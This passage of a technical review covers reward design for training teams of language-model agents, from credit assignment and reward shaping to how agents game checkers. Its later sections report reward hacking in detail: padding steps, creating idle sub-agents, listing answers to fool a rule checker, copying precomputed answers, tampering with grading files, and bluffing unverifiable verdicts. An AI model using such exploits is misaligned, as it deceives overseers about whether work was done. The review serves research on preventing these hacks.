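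C3 can require less compute than it appears to because it reuses the start of each rollout. In the example above, two plans and eight solutions make ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would need sixteen. In Chen and colleagues' comparison with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method with a learned central critic. But the gains there were smaller than the large gain on MATH500, which came with a limit of 512 tokens per response. C3 improved on the starting model by 2.26 points over four benchmarks and MAPPO by 1.17, with only one trained model per method.

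Running the alternatives also gave better estimates than predicting their value. Chen and colleagues built a reference ranking of alternative messages by running each one 16 times. C3's ranking from four runs correlated at 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A critic trained on the same rollouts reached only 0.29.

That accuracy did not extend to long chains of agents. The researchers tested whether two halves of C3's runs ranked alternatives for the first message in the same order. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message in the ten-agent chain hardly affected the result, so there was little to rank. Longer chains also divide a fixed budget among more messages, and eight rollouts spread over five messages allow fewer than two alternatives for each.

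C3 has to restore everything that could affect the rest of the work, including tool results, memory and decisions about which agent acts next. Restoring a conversation doesn't undo a purchase or a change to a website, so C3's estimates aren't guaranteed to hold for agents that act on the outside world.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested removing agents on pairs of agents. They found that it often improved the agents' reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets. Combining several methods might help, but Zhang warns that the same message could then earn credit twice, once for itself and once through the decision that led to it.

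Finer credit does little for a team that never succeeds. If every continuation fails, the advantages in both C3 and Dr. MAS are all zero. SHARP can still provide a training signal if masking a sub-agent turns a failure into a success, and MarsRL's verifier agent can learn to recognise wrong solutions even if the team never finds a right one. But under any of these methods, a solver whose attempts all score 0 learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

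## Can intermediate rewards be added without inviting hacking again?

With only an outcome reward, a group of rollouts often provides no learning signal, so trainers have good reason to bring back some intermediate rewards. They can avoid rewarding padding as much as before by removing these rewards before training ends, making them cancel out over a rollout, giving them only when the final result is correct, or giving them only for steps that a program can check. Each of these designs blocks some hacks and leaves others open, and there is still little evidence from teams of language models.

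The earlier padding example, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for each plausible step, shows what each design changes. For the last row, we assume a program finds that only four of each policy's steps add anything new.

| When the trainer pays for steps | Five steps, 60% success | Fifteen steps, 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Early in training only (totals at the end) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
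| Always, but the payments cancel out | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Only if the final answer is correct | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only if a program confirms that the step is new | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The five-step policy comes out ahead in every row except the first, though some of these designs fail for other pairs of policies.

### Rewards that fade out

Moonshot used temporary rewards to teach the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 to work with sub-agents. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives this formula:

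reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, r_finish is the rate at which sub-agents complete their subtasks, and r_perf scores the result of the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the two auxiliary rewards, r_parallel and r_finish.

Each auxiliary reward addresses a different failure. In serial collapse, the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate. In spurious parallelism, which Moonshot classes as reward hacking, it creates many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task.

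Moonshot doesn't give the weights of the two auxiliary rewards, so the figures below are invented. They assume that both weights are 0.3 and that an untrained orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 30% of the time when it divides the task among sub-agents, which complete 80% of their subtasks.

| What the orchestrator does | Task result only | With the creation reward | With both auxiliary rewards |
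|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divides the task | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Creates sub-agents that never finish, and works alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives sub-agents trivial errands, and works alone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

If only the task result is rewarded, the orchestrator scores highest by working alone and never practises delegating. A reward for creating sub-agents makes delegating worthwhile, but the orchestrator scores even higher by creating sub-agents that do nothing. Adding a reward for completed subtasks makes dividing the work score higher than creating idle sub-agents. The orchestrator can still collect this reward by assigning trivial subtasks, at least if any finished subtask counts.

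Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero as training proceeds. Kimi's launch post describes this as encouraging parallel work early and then shifting towards task success. In the example, the rewards return to those in the first column. If the orchestrator has meanwhile learned to succeed 70% of the time by dividing the task, it will keep doing so because that now gets more reward than working alone.

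Fading out the intermediate reward removes the incentive to create needless sub-agents, but an orchestrator that has learned to create them may continue, because it loses no reward as long as they don't affect the result. It may also have spent so much of its training creating them that it never learned to divide a task well.

Moonshot also limits the length of a rollout, which it measures in critical steps. A rollout consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either acts itself or starts a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts:

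critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a task needs 60 searches and one final step to write the answer. Starting a group of sub-agents takes the orchestrator one step.

| How the orchestrator organises the searches | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does all 60 itself | 61 | 61 |
| Gives four sub-agents 15 each | 62 | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 |
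| Gives one sub-agent 45 and three others 5 each | 62 | 1 + 45 + 1 = 47 |
| Gives four sub-agents 15 each, and ten more a one-step errand | 72 | 1 + 15 + 1 = 17 |

A limit on critical steps favours an even division of the work. Ten needless sub-agents don't help the orchestrator stay within the limit, but they don't count against it either. A trainer who wanted to discourage them would also have to penalise total steps.

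Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as broad searches and downloads of many files. The prompts didn't include instructions to delegate. Because delegating helps the orchestrator finish these tasks, the reward for the task result already encourages it, and there is no extra reward to exploit.

Only the orchestrator learned during this training. The sub-agents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training procedure treated their answers as text for the orchestrator to read, like search results. Moonshot froze them partly because the final result doesn't show which sub-agents worked well. Frozen sub-agents can't learn to be lazy or to exploit the orchestrator's rewards, but they also can't learn to work better with the orchestrator, as the sub-agents in Xu and colleagues' table-filling team could.

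The resulting team achieved an F1 score of 79.0% on WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering many facts from the web, compared with 72.8% for a single K2.5 agent (72.7% in the report's results table). The team also cut latency by a factor of up to 4.5. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, the score rose from 60.6% with a single agent to 78.4% with the team. Much of this gain may come from having more room for text, since a single agent that discarded its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9%.

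These comparisons show the value of using a team, but they don't isolate the effect of the temporary auxiliary rewards. Moonshot published no runs that omitted these rewards, kept them from fading, or let the sub-agents learn. It also didn't report how often the system created unnecessary sub-agents. It's therefore unclear how much each part contributed, or whether fading out the rewards prevented any hacking.

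*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes PIES, a method that also lowers the weight of an added reward until it reaches zero. This preserves the best policy because the final reward is the original one. It is less clear when to lower the weight. Zhang found no theory of such schedules for teams of language models and points out that an orchestrator can later exploit the same reward that got it to delegate early on. Zhang suggests basing the schedule on a measurable sign that the behaviour has settled, rather than on the number of training steps.

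### Rewards that cancel out

A trainer can keep an intermediate reward throughout training if it adds up to the same amount for every rollout. Potential-based shaping does this. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. For a team of language models, the state could be the whole conversation so far, and Φ could be an estimate of how close the team is to an answer. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

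F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps into the rollout counts for γᵗ times its value. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over any number of steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the trainer also sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so the agents can't change it.

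In the padding example, let γ be 1 and Φ be 0.1 times the number of plausible steps written so far. Each plausible step still earns 0.1 when the agent writes it. Submitting the answer resets Φ to 0, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward after five steps and 1.5 after fifteen. The extra rewards therefore total 0 for both policies. If the trainer didn't reset Φ at the end, the fifteen-step policy would keep its 1.5 points.

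Potential-based shaping meets the strict condition Skalse and colleagues proved for a proxy to work on all policies, since adding the same constant to every policy's value leaves their ranking unchanged. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. Even if a trainer used a judge that overrates long answers as the potential, the policy with the highest outcome reward would still rank first.

The extra rewards can still affect learning because they arrive at different times. Suppose γ is 1 and a method credits each step with all the rewards from that point on, as MAGRPO does for each turn. The extra rewards from state s onwards then add up to −Φ(s). If success earns a reward of 1, a team that succeeds from a state with a potential of 0.9 gets a credit of 0.1 for the steps that follow, while a team that succeeds from a state with a potential of 0.2 gets 0.8. The shaping therefore gives more credit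 for succeeding from a bad position than from a good one.

Ordinary GRPO does not benefit from potential-based shaping. Every rollout on a question starts from the same state, so the shaping adds the same constant to each rollout's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The shaping is useful only with a method that gives different steps different credit.

The guarantee also holds for several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives each agent i its own potential Φᵢ and proves that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Added rewards that don't take this form can change the equilibria of some games.

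Shaping that keeps the same equilibria also keeps the bad ones. For example, it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which the coder ignores every report and the reviewer never writes any. Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach, but *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that it may raise or lower performance, depending on the task and the potential.

The shaping and the learning method must also use the same γ. Suppose the shaping uses 1 and the learning method uses 0.95. An agent that raises the potential by 1 and lowers it again one step later gains 1 and loses only 0.95 after discounting, so it can collect extra reward by going back and forth. *SAT-MARL* used these two values in most of its experiments and found that the mismatch made little practical difference. It also notes that the deep-learning methods it used have not been proven to find the best policy anyway.

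*ARMS* (2026) proves a related result for environments in which the same actions always have the same effect. A new reward preserves the Nash equilibria in these environments if it keeps each agent's complete rollouts in the same order as the original reward. For example, an agent that can earn 0, 0.5 or 1 under one reward and 0, 0.1 or 5 under another should choose the same rollout under both. Teams of language models rarely work in such predictable environments, because teammates choose their words partly at random and a search may return different pages on different days. When chance affects the outcome, an agent has to weigh risks, so the size of the differences between rewards matters as well as their order.

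Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted these ideas to language models in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, a short paper at the multi-agent conference AAMAS. They consider a single model that receives a sparse reward from a checker and a dense reward from a process reward model. Their simpler method, a form of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the rollout's average step reward from each step:

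new step reward = step reward − average step reward in the rollout

If three steps score +1, +1 and −1, their average is 1/3. Subtracting that average from each score gives new rewards of +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33, which add up to 0. If a model writes fifteen steps that all score +1, every new reward is 0. Adding extra steps therefore can't raise the total, and a weak step still gets a lower reward than the good steps around it.

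The researchers tested this on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each step is labeled +1 or −1, and each solution is labeled by whether its final answer is right or wrong. For each question, they looked for the solution with the highest sum of outcome and step rewards. They also tested an earlier correction method, DELTA, and their own method, ADOPS.

| Step rewards | Wrong answers with the top total | Right answers below the top total |
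|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| DELTA | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADOPS | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are shares of all solutions. The 3.2% is the clearer sign of hackable rewards because it means about 2,700 wrong solutions had the highest total for their question. The 44.8% includes right answers that lost only to other right answers with more steps, which matters less if the trainer only wants correct answers.

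The zeros for GRM follow from the arithmetic, since the step rewards always cancel and leave only the outcome reward. They confirm that the method works as intended, but the paper reports no training run, so it doesn't show that these step rewards speed up learning or reduce hacking.

In a team, the trainer would have to subtract a separate average for each agent. Suppose two agents write five steps each, and a process reward model gives all of one agent's steps +1 and all of the other's −1. The average over the whole rollout is 0, so subtracting it leaves the first agent with 5 points. If it could earn those points with plausible padding, it would have the same incentive to pad as before.

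ADOPS adjusts step rewards according to whether the final answer is right. It lowers a wrong solution's step rewards if its total would otherwise reach that of the best right solution, and it raises the step rewards of right solutions that fall short. Wrong solutions below that ceiling keep their step rewards. This can provide a signal when every attempt fails, but the most plausible-looking failure then gets the highest reward. The guarantee covers the best policy, and a model that never finds a right answer could still learn to pad its solutions.

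### Rewards that depend on success

A simpler way to tie step rewards to the result is to give them only when the result is correct. According to Zhang, the training systems MATPO and Agent Lightning do this for tool calls, so a call doesn't earn the reward just by running without an error.

The earlier research team earned 0.05 per search and could collect a full point by repeating one search twenty times. With a conditional reward, those searches earn nothing unless the team answers correctly. The team can still increase its reward by adding extra searches to a correct answer, which earns 2.0 with twenty searches but only 1.1 with two.

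With enough padding, a less reliable policy can even earn more reward. At 0.1 per step, the five-step policy with 60% success earns 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 on average, while a policy that writes thirty steps and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

A cap on the bonus limits the damage. If a successful rollout can earn at most b in bonuses, a policy with success rate p earns between p and p(1 + b). A policy with a lower success rate q can overtake it only if

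q(1 + b) > p

If the bonus is capped at 0.1, only a policy that succeeds more than about 54.5% of the time can earn more reward than one that succeeds 60% of the time. The trainer doesn't need to know how much padding the agents can produce, which they would need to know if the bonus were uncapped.

Conditional rewards don't help when every rollout in a group fails, because the rewards are all zero. When every rollout succeeds, the bonus determines the whole GRPO update, as an unconditional bonus does when every rollout fails. If the bonus is for searches, the model learns to search more on tasks it can already do. The cap doesn't prevent this, so a conditional bonus works best when it rewards something the designers want for its own sake.

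Moonshot used one to shorten a single model's answers. Its method, Toggle, gives each problem a length budget taken from the lengths of correct answers. In some phases of training, a correct answer over the budget earns nothing, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a set threshold. If the threshold were 50% and the model solved a problem in two of eight attempts, both correct answers would earn the full reward at any length. If it solved the problem in six of eight, only the correct answers within the budget would.

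The condition keeps the model from trading accuracy for brevity on problems that are still hard for it. Moonshot removes the budget between these phases because models trained under a rigid limit had failed to use extra length when they later needed it. In tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% on average with little effect on performance. The model also repeated its checks and mechanical calculations less often.

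### Paying for information that a program can measure

The three designs above limit what an agent can gain from a misleading step score. A trainer can also try to make the score exact. MarsRL does this for whole roles by comparing the verifier agent's verdict with the reference answer, but it's harder to score a message exactly when its value depends on what the teammates already know.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a simple game in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Their method, CoSIR, gives two to four agents parts of a table that rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and the team must find the option with the highest total. The agents discuss the ratings in ordinary language, then each gives a private answer.

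A program calculates how likely each option is to be best, given what one agent knows. It considers all the complete tables that match the agent's ratings and have a single winner, and calculates the share in which each option wins. In a simplified example with two options, B's total is 1, and A's known ratings also add up to 1, with one rating missing. The missing rating could bring A's total to 0, 1 or 2. The program excludes the tie, and A wins in one of the two remaining tables, so its probability of being best is 1/2. If a teammate reports that the missing rating is +1, that probability rises to 1.

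CoSIR uses these probabilities to calculate the team's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the correct option would be to the agents:

team surprisal = − sum over agents of log₂ P(correct option, given what the agent knows)

A message is worth the amount by which it lowers this number, measured in bits. Suppose one agent shares a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits to −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. The training environment makes each listener miss an ordinary message 30% of the time, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7, which gives 1.4 bits.

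An agent could try to earn this reward by inventing a helpful rating. The program therefore checks every statement against the true table and against what the speaker had seen or heard:

| What the agent states | Reward |
|---|---|
| A true rating from its own briefing or a teammate's report | The information value, or 0 if that is negative, minus 0.01 |
| A rating it has no basis for, even if it happens to be true | Never positive, with a further penalty of 0.04 for fabrication |
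| A teammate's false report, passed on faithfully | −0.01 |
| A true rating that every listener already knows | −0.01 |

Agents also earn a reward for asking questions. The program calculates how much a truthful answer would lower the team's surprisal and credits the question with up to two bits. It reduces the credit if the teammate may not get another turn. An agent gets no credit for repeating a question while it is still waiting for the answer. It loses 0.10 if it asks for a rating it already has, or if it leaves a question unanswered when it could answer it.

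CoSIR also rewards the agents' private answers for adding up the known ratings correctly and for choosing an option that the evidence makes likely. An agent can score well even if misleading evidence leads it to the wrong option, while a correct guess that goes against the evidence scores badly. This rewards agents for using what they have heard, which a check on the final choice alone can't do.

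The reward for sharing resembles potential-based shaping, since it rewards a change in a quantity that depends on what the agents know. But the rewards don't cancel, because a true statement never earns a negative information reward. Suppose an agent first shares the correct option's one poor rating, which lowers the probability a listener assigns to that option from 1/2 to 1/4, and then shares a good rating that brings it back to 1/2. Before the adjustment for missed messages, the speaker earns 0 for the first message and one bit for the second, even though the listener has gained nothing overall. An agent could therefore gain a little by choosing the order of its facts. This gain is limited because the table contains only twenty ratings and repeating them earns nothing.

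Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three small models, with each model playing every member of its team. They compared CoSIR with training that rewarded only the team's final result in the same game, and tested both on seven collaboration tasks that the models hadn't trained on. One of them, HiddenBench, requires agents to pool private facts to make a decision. The table gives the average over the seven tasks.

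| Model | Before training | Trained on the final result | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 29.7% | 30.2% | 33.7% |

CoSIR beat outcome-only training by about three points with each model. It scored higher on all seven tasks with Qwen3-8B and on six of seven with each of the other models. The exceptions were a tie on a mathematics task with Qwen3-4B and a narrow loss on HiddenBench with Gemma.

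Some of the advantage may come from the amount of feedback. CoSIR sampled and scored sixteen possible messages at each turn, while the outcome-only version scored the whole discussion once. The experiment supports detailed, checkable rewards as a training signal, but the researchers didn't count how often either version hacked its reward.

The trained agents shared more. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. In one test on another task, four agents had to count how often a word appeared in lists divided among them. The correct total was five, but the untrained team settled on 18. In the trained team, one agent also miscounted its list, but it wrote the list out, and a teammate spotted the error.

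Other habits hardly changed. A language model looked for failures in discussions from three of the tasks. It found repeated steps in about 85% of the discussions and information being withheld in about 19%, both before and after training. Ignoring a teammate's input became less common, falling from 26.3% to 22.8%.

CoSIR's scores are exact only because the game's program knows every fact and who holds it. The researchers point out that an open-ended task would need another way to value information. Even in the game, a fixed language model helps extract the ratings from the agents' messages, so agents might learn phrasings that it misreads. The approach looks most useful for teaching general habits of sharing and asking in a simple setting, as the gains on unseen tasks suggest.

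### Penalties that agents can't collect

When a program can't measure whether a step was useful, it can often still recognise one that was useless. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used this in *Lean4AgenticRL* to train single agents on software and command-line tasks. Their reward has three parts:

- The outcome reward is +1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it doesn't.
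- The stage reward is +1 or −1 for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix. Programs in Lean and Python check some of the conditions, and a language-model judge assesses the rest.
- The tool-call reward is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 otherwise.

The rules cover the third identical command in a row, commands that only wait, do nothing, or print fixed text, scripts that do the same, steps before the end that take no action, and rerunning a command when nothing has changed. Since the tool-call reward is never positive, an agent can't earn anything by making more calls.

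The stage reward has a weight of 0.5 if the rollout passes the tests and 0.2 if it fails, so a step that breaks no rule earns 1.5 or 0.5 in a successful rollout and −0.8 or −1.2 in a failed one. Every stage in a failed rollout therefore earns less than any stage in a successful one. The researchers use the stage and tool-call rewards only in groups where no rollout passes or at least 75% do, because the outcome reward is least informative there. In all other groups, they use the outcome reward alone.

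These limits don't protect a group in which every rollout fails. The method compares steps from the same stage and divides by their standard deviation, so the gap between −0.8 and −1.2 can count as much as the gap between success and failure. In such a group, training strongly reinforces an agent for fooling the judge.

When the researchers removed the tool-call penalties, the agent learned to fool the judge. It printed messages and repeated commands that changed nothing, apparently to look as if it were repeatedly trying to fix the problem. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than with the full reward. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% before training. After 30 updates, it solved 56.0% with the penalties and 49.4% without them.

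Training on the outcome reward alone did even worse. The model improved for about 15 updates, then fell back to near its starting level by update 20. This suggests that the stage reward helped more than it hurt, at least over a short run, even though the agent was partly hacking it.

The penalties can catch only the behaviors listed in the six rules. An agent that opened a different irrelevant file each time would not be penalized. The rules might also penalize an agent that had good reason to retry an unreliable download. Wang, Friedland and colleagues saw almost no hacking of the listed kinds with the full reward, but they chose the rules to match hacks they already knew about.

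## How do agents game the check on the final result?

A checker tests a limited property of a result, such as whether a program passes twenty particular tests, so agents can pass the check without solving the task. They can also interfere with the check itself, or guess when a confident wrong answer carries no penalty.

Most of the evidence comes from single agents, but it is relevant to teams because trainers use the same checkers for both, and a checker scores a result the same way however many agents produced it. When the reward is shared, every member also gains from a hack. For example, honest repairs by the coder and the reviewer pass the tests 60% of the time. If the coder finds a shortcut that always passes, a reviewer that objects to it lowers the team's average reward from 1 to 0.6. The reviewer therefore learns to stay silent, as it did under the judge.

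### Passing without the intended solution

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave single models a rule-finding task. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can have many wordings, so the usual checker applies the model's answer to the listed trains and tests whether it gives the correct labels.

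Some models listed the eastbound trains one by one instead of finding a rule. Such a list gets every label right but can't classify a new train. GPT-5 once made its list look like a rule by stating that a train was eastbound if it contained one particular car, or another, and so on.

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by renaming all the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other features. A real rule still produces the right labels, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on closed models too.

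| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems | Solved with a real rule, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% |

On the hardest problems, the original checker would have passed about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers and only 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems.

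Eight models that the researchers classed as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, took no shortcuts. This comparison is weakened because the researchers had to presume how companies trained the closed models, and because two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts, though Olmo 3.1 took some after more of the same training.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the check on renamed trains. Around step 250, the first copy's score on renamed trains levelled off while its reward kept climbing, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

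The stricter check removed this shortcut, but it also tests only a finite number of cases. A list that identified each train by its unique combination of features instead of its name would still pass after the trains were renamed.

### Interfering with the check

An agent with access to files and tools can sometimes reach the checker itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, one agent at a time, on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Some of the grading files were in the agent's workspace, as they are in many public benchmarks. A separate grader that the agent could not reach recomputed the correct results, and Thaman used a set of rules to search the activity logs for exploits.

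The exploits Thaman describes include tampering with the scoring code, reading the grader's files, and faking the output of skipped steps. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. The submission was correct, so even a perfect check of the final result would have given it full marks.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
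|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offered the same exploits, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, though the rise for a model that started at zero could be chance. Exploits also became more common when Thaman chained tasks together. The rate rose most sharply at five tasks, the first chain length at which agents had to produce something they couldn't check themselves.

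R1-Zero's exploit rate is 13.3 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, although the two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards to avoid reward hacking, but rewarding checked answers on one set of tasks evidently doesn't stop a model from exploiting the grading on another. Thaman calls the comparison observational, however, because the models differ in everything that followed the initial training. V3 had supervised fine-tuning on examples and some reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The missing fine-tuning may explain part of the gap.

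Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the grading files, verifying individual steps, randomising intermediate outputs and accepting only strictly formatted submissions. Averaged over models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The most effective single measure, which protected the grading files and tightened the submission format, cut exploits by 41.5%, compared with 87.7% for all the measures together.

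The rules used to search the logs can miss new kinds of exploit, so the true rates may be higher. Reading the agents' reasoning would not catch every exploit either, because among models that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came with no explicit justification. The other 72% came with one, often that the shortcut was more efficient.

### Guessing when a wrong answer costs nothing

Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model never to admit ignorance, even when the checker makes no mistakes.

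Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a related problem in which one of two verdicts earns a reward without proof. A single model reads a Python function and labels it correct or buggy. If it chooses "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Tests can't confirm that a function is correct, so a trainer who relies on them will also reward "correct" for a buggy function whenever the tests miss the bug. The researchers imitated this by always giving "correct" a reward of *b*. A "buggy" verdict earns *r* if the program confirms the failing input and nothing otherwise.

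If the model finds a valid failing input with probability *p*, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns *p* × *r* on average, and the bluff earns *b* for certain. Honesty pays when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

With *p* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.4, an honest attempt earns 0.28 and the bluff earns 0.30, so training favours the bluff. If *r* rises to 0.5, an honest attempt earns 0.35. A reviewer in a team faces the same choice if it earns a reward for approving code with bugs that the tests miss.

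The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model once at each of several values of this payoff ratio. The results below are from step 100.

| Payoff ratio | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

The model collapsed into bluffing just below 1, as the formula predicts. But a ratio slightly above 1 was not enough for a good start, because "correct" is the right verdict on half the functions. Learning to say it there also makes the model say it more often about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this pull, κ, so that honesty rises at a given step only if

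*p* × *r* / *b* > 1 + κ

*p* gives more weight to functions on which the model's verdict still varies. For the coding model, the ratio in the table would have had to be about 2.1 at the start. The influence fades once the model has settled on the right verdict for correct functions, so the run at 1.25 could recover. At 3, the influence went the other way. The large reward for finding bugs also affected the model's verdicts on correct functions, and it called more than half of them buggy.

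Real checking also makes honesty more likely during training. On a logic task in which the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given rules, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker first drifted towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honest verdicts. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or below. The lottery gave the model no reason to improve, but the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 and honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing.

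This suggests rewarding verified attempts generously at first and lowering the reward once the model is more skilled. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained this way never fell below 67% honest verdicts in three runs. With the lower reward from the start, the same model's share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" worthwhile, but its size matters. If a wrong answer costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0. For a model that is right 70.1% of the time, the break-even penalty is 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov tried several penalties on school mathematics problems:

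- At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model said "I don't know" on 1% and 3% of problems in two runs, compared with 2% before training.
- At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy had improved enough to make answering worthwhile.
- At four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99% of problems in both runs, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

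The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does, which shifts the threshold, so trainers can't copy the numbers directly. The advice to measure a model's success rate before setting the rewards should apply more easily to other setups.

### Isolating and repairing the checker

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how many existing checkers an agent could fool. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, without showing them the checkers' code. The models found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%).

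The researchers first defend the checker by moving it into a separate sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the agent can't modify. They transfer only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. This stops direct tampering, but an agent can still submit files that mislead the checker.

A repair loop then looks for the remaining flaws. One model, the hacker, reads the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A second model, the fixer, patches any flaw the hacker exploits. Before accepting a patch, the system reviews it for weakened checks, replays known honest solutions, and has a fresh agent solve the task. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the loop repeats for up to 15 rounds.

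OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did the repairs on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers then tested 102 tasks with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, whose results per attempt were:

| State of the checker | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without hints | With known exploits as hints | With the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
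| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Separate and repaired, without validating patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation alone blocked most known exploits but did little against an attacker that could read the code. Repairs helped against that attacker, but 63.1% of its attacks still succeeded. Without validation (last row), the fixer blocked more attacks but also rejected many honest solutions, so training with that checker would often punish good work.

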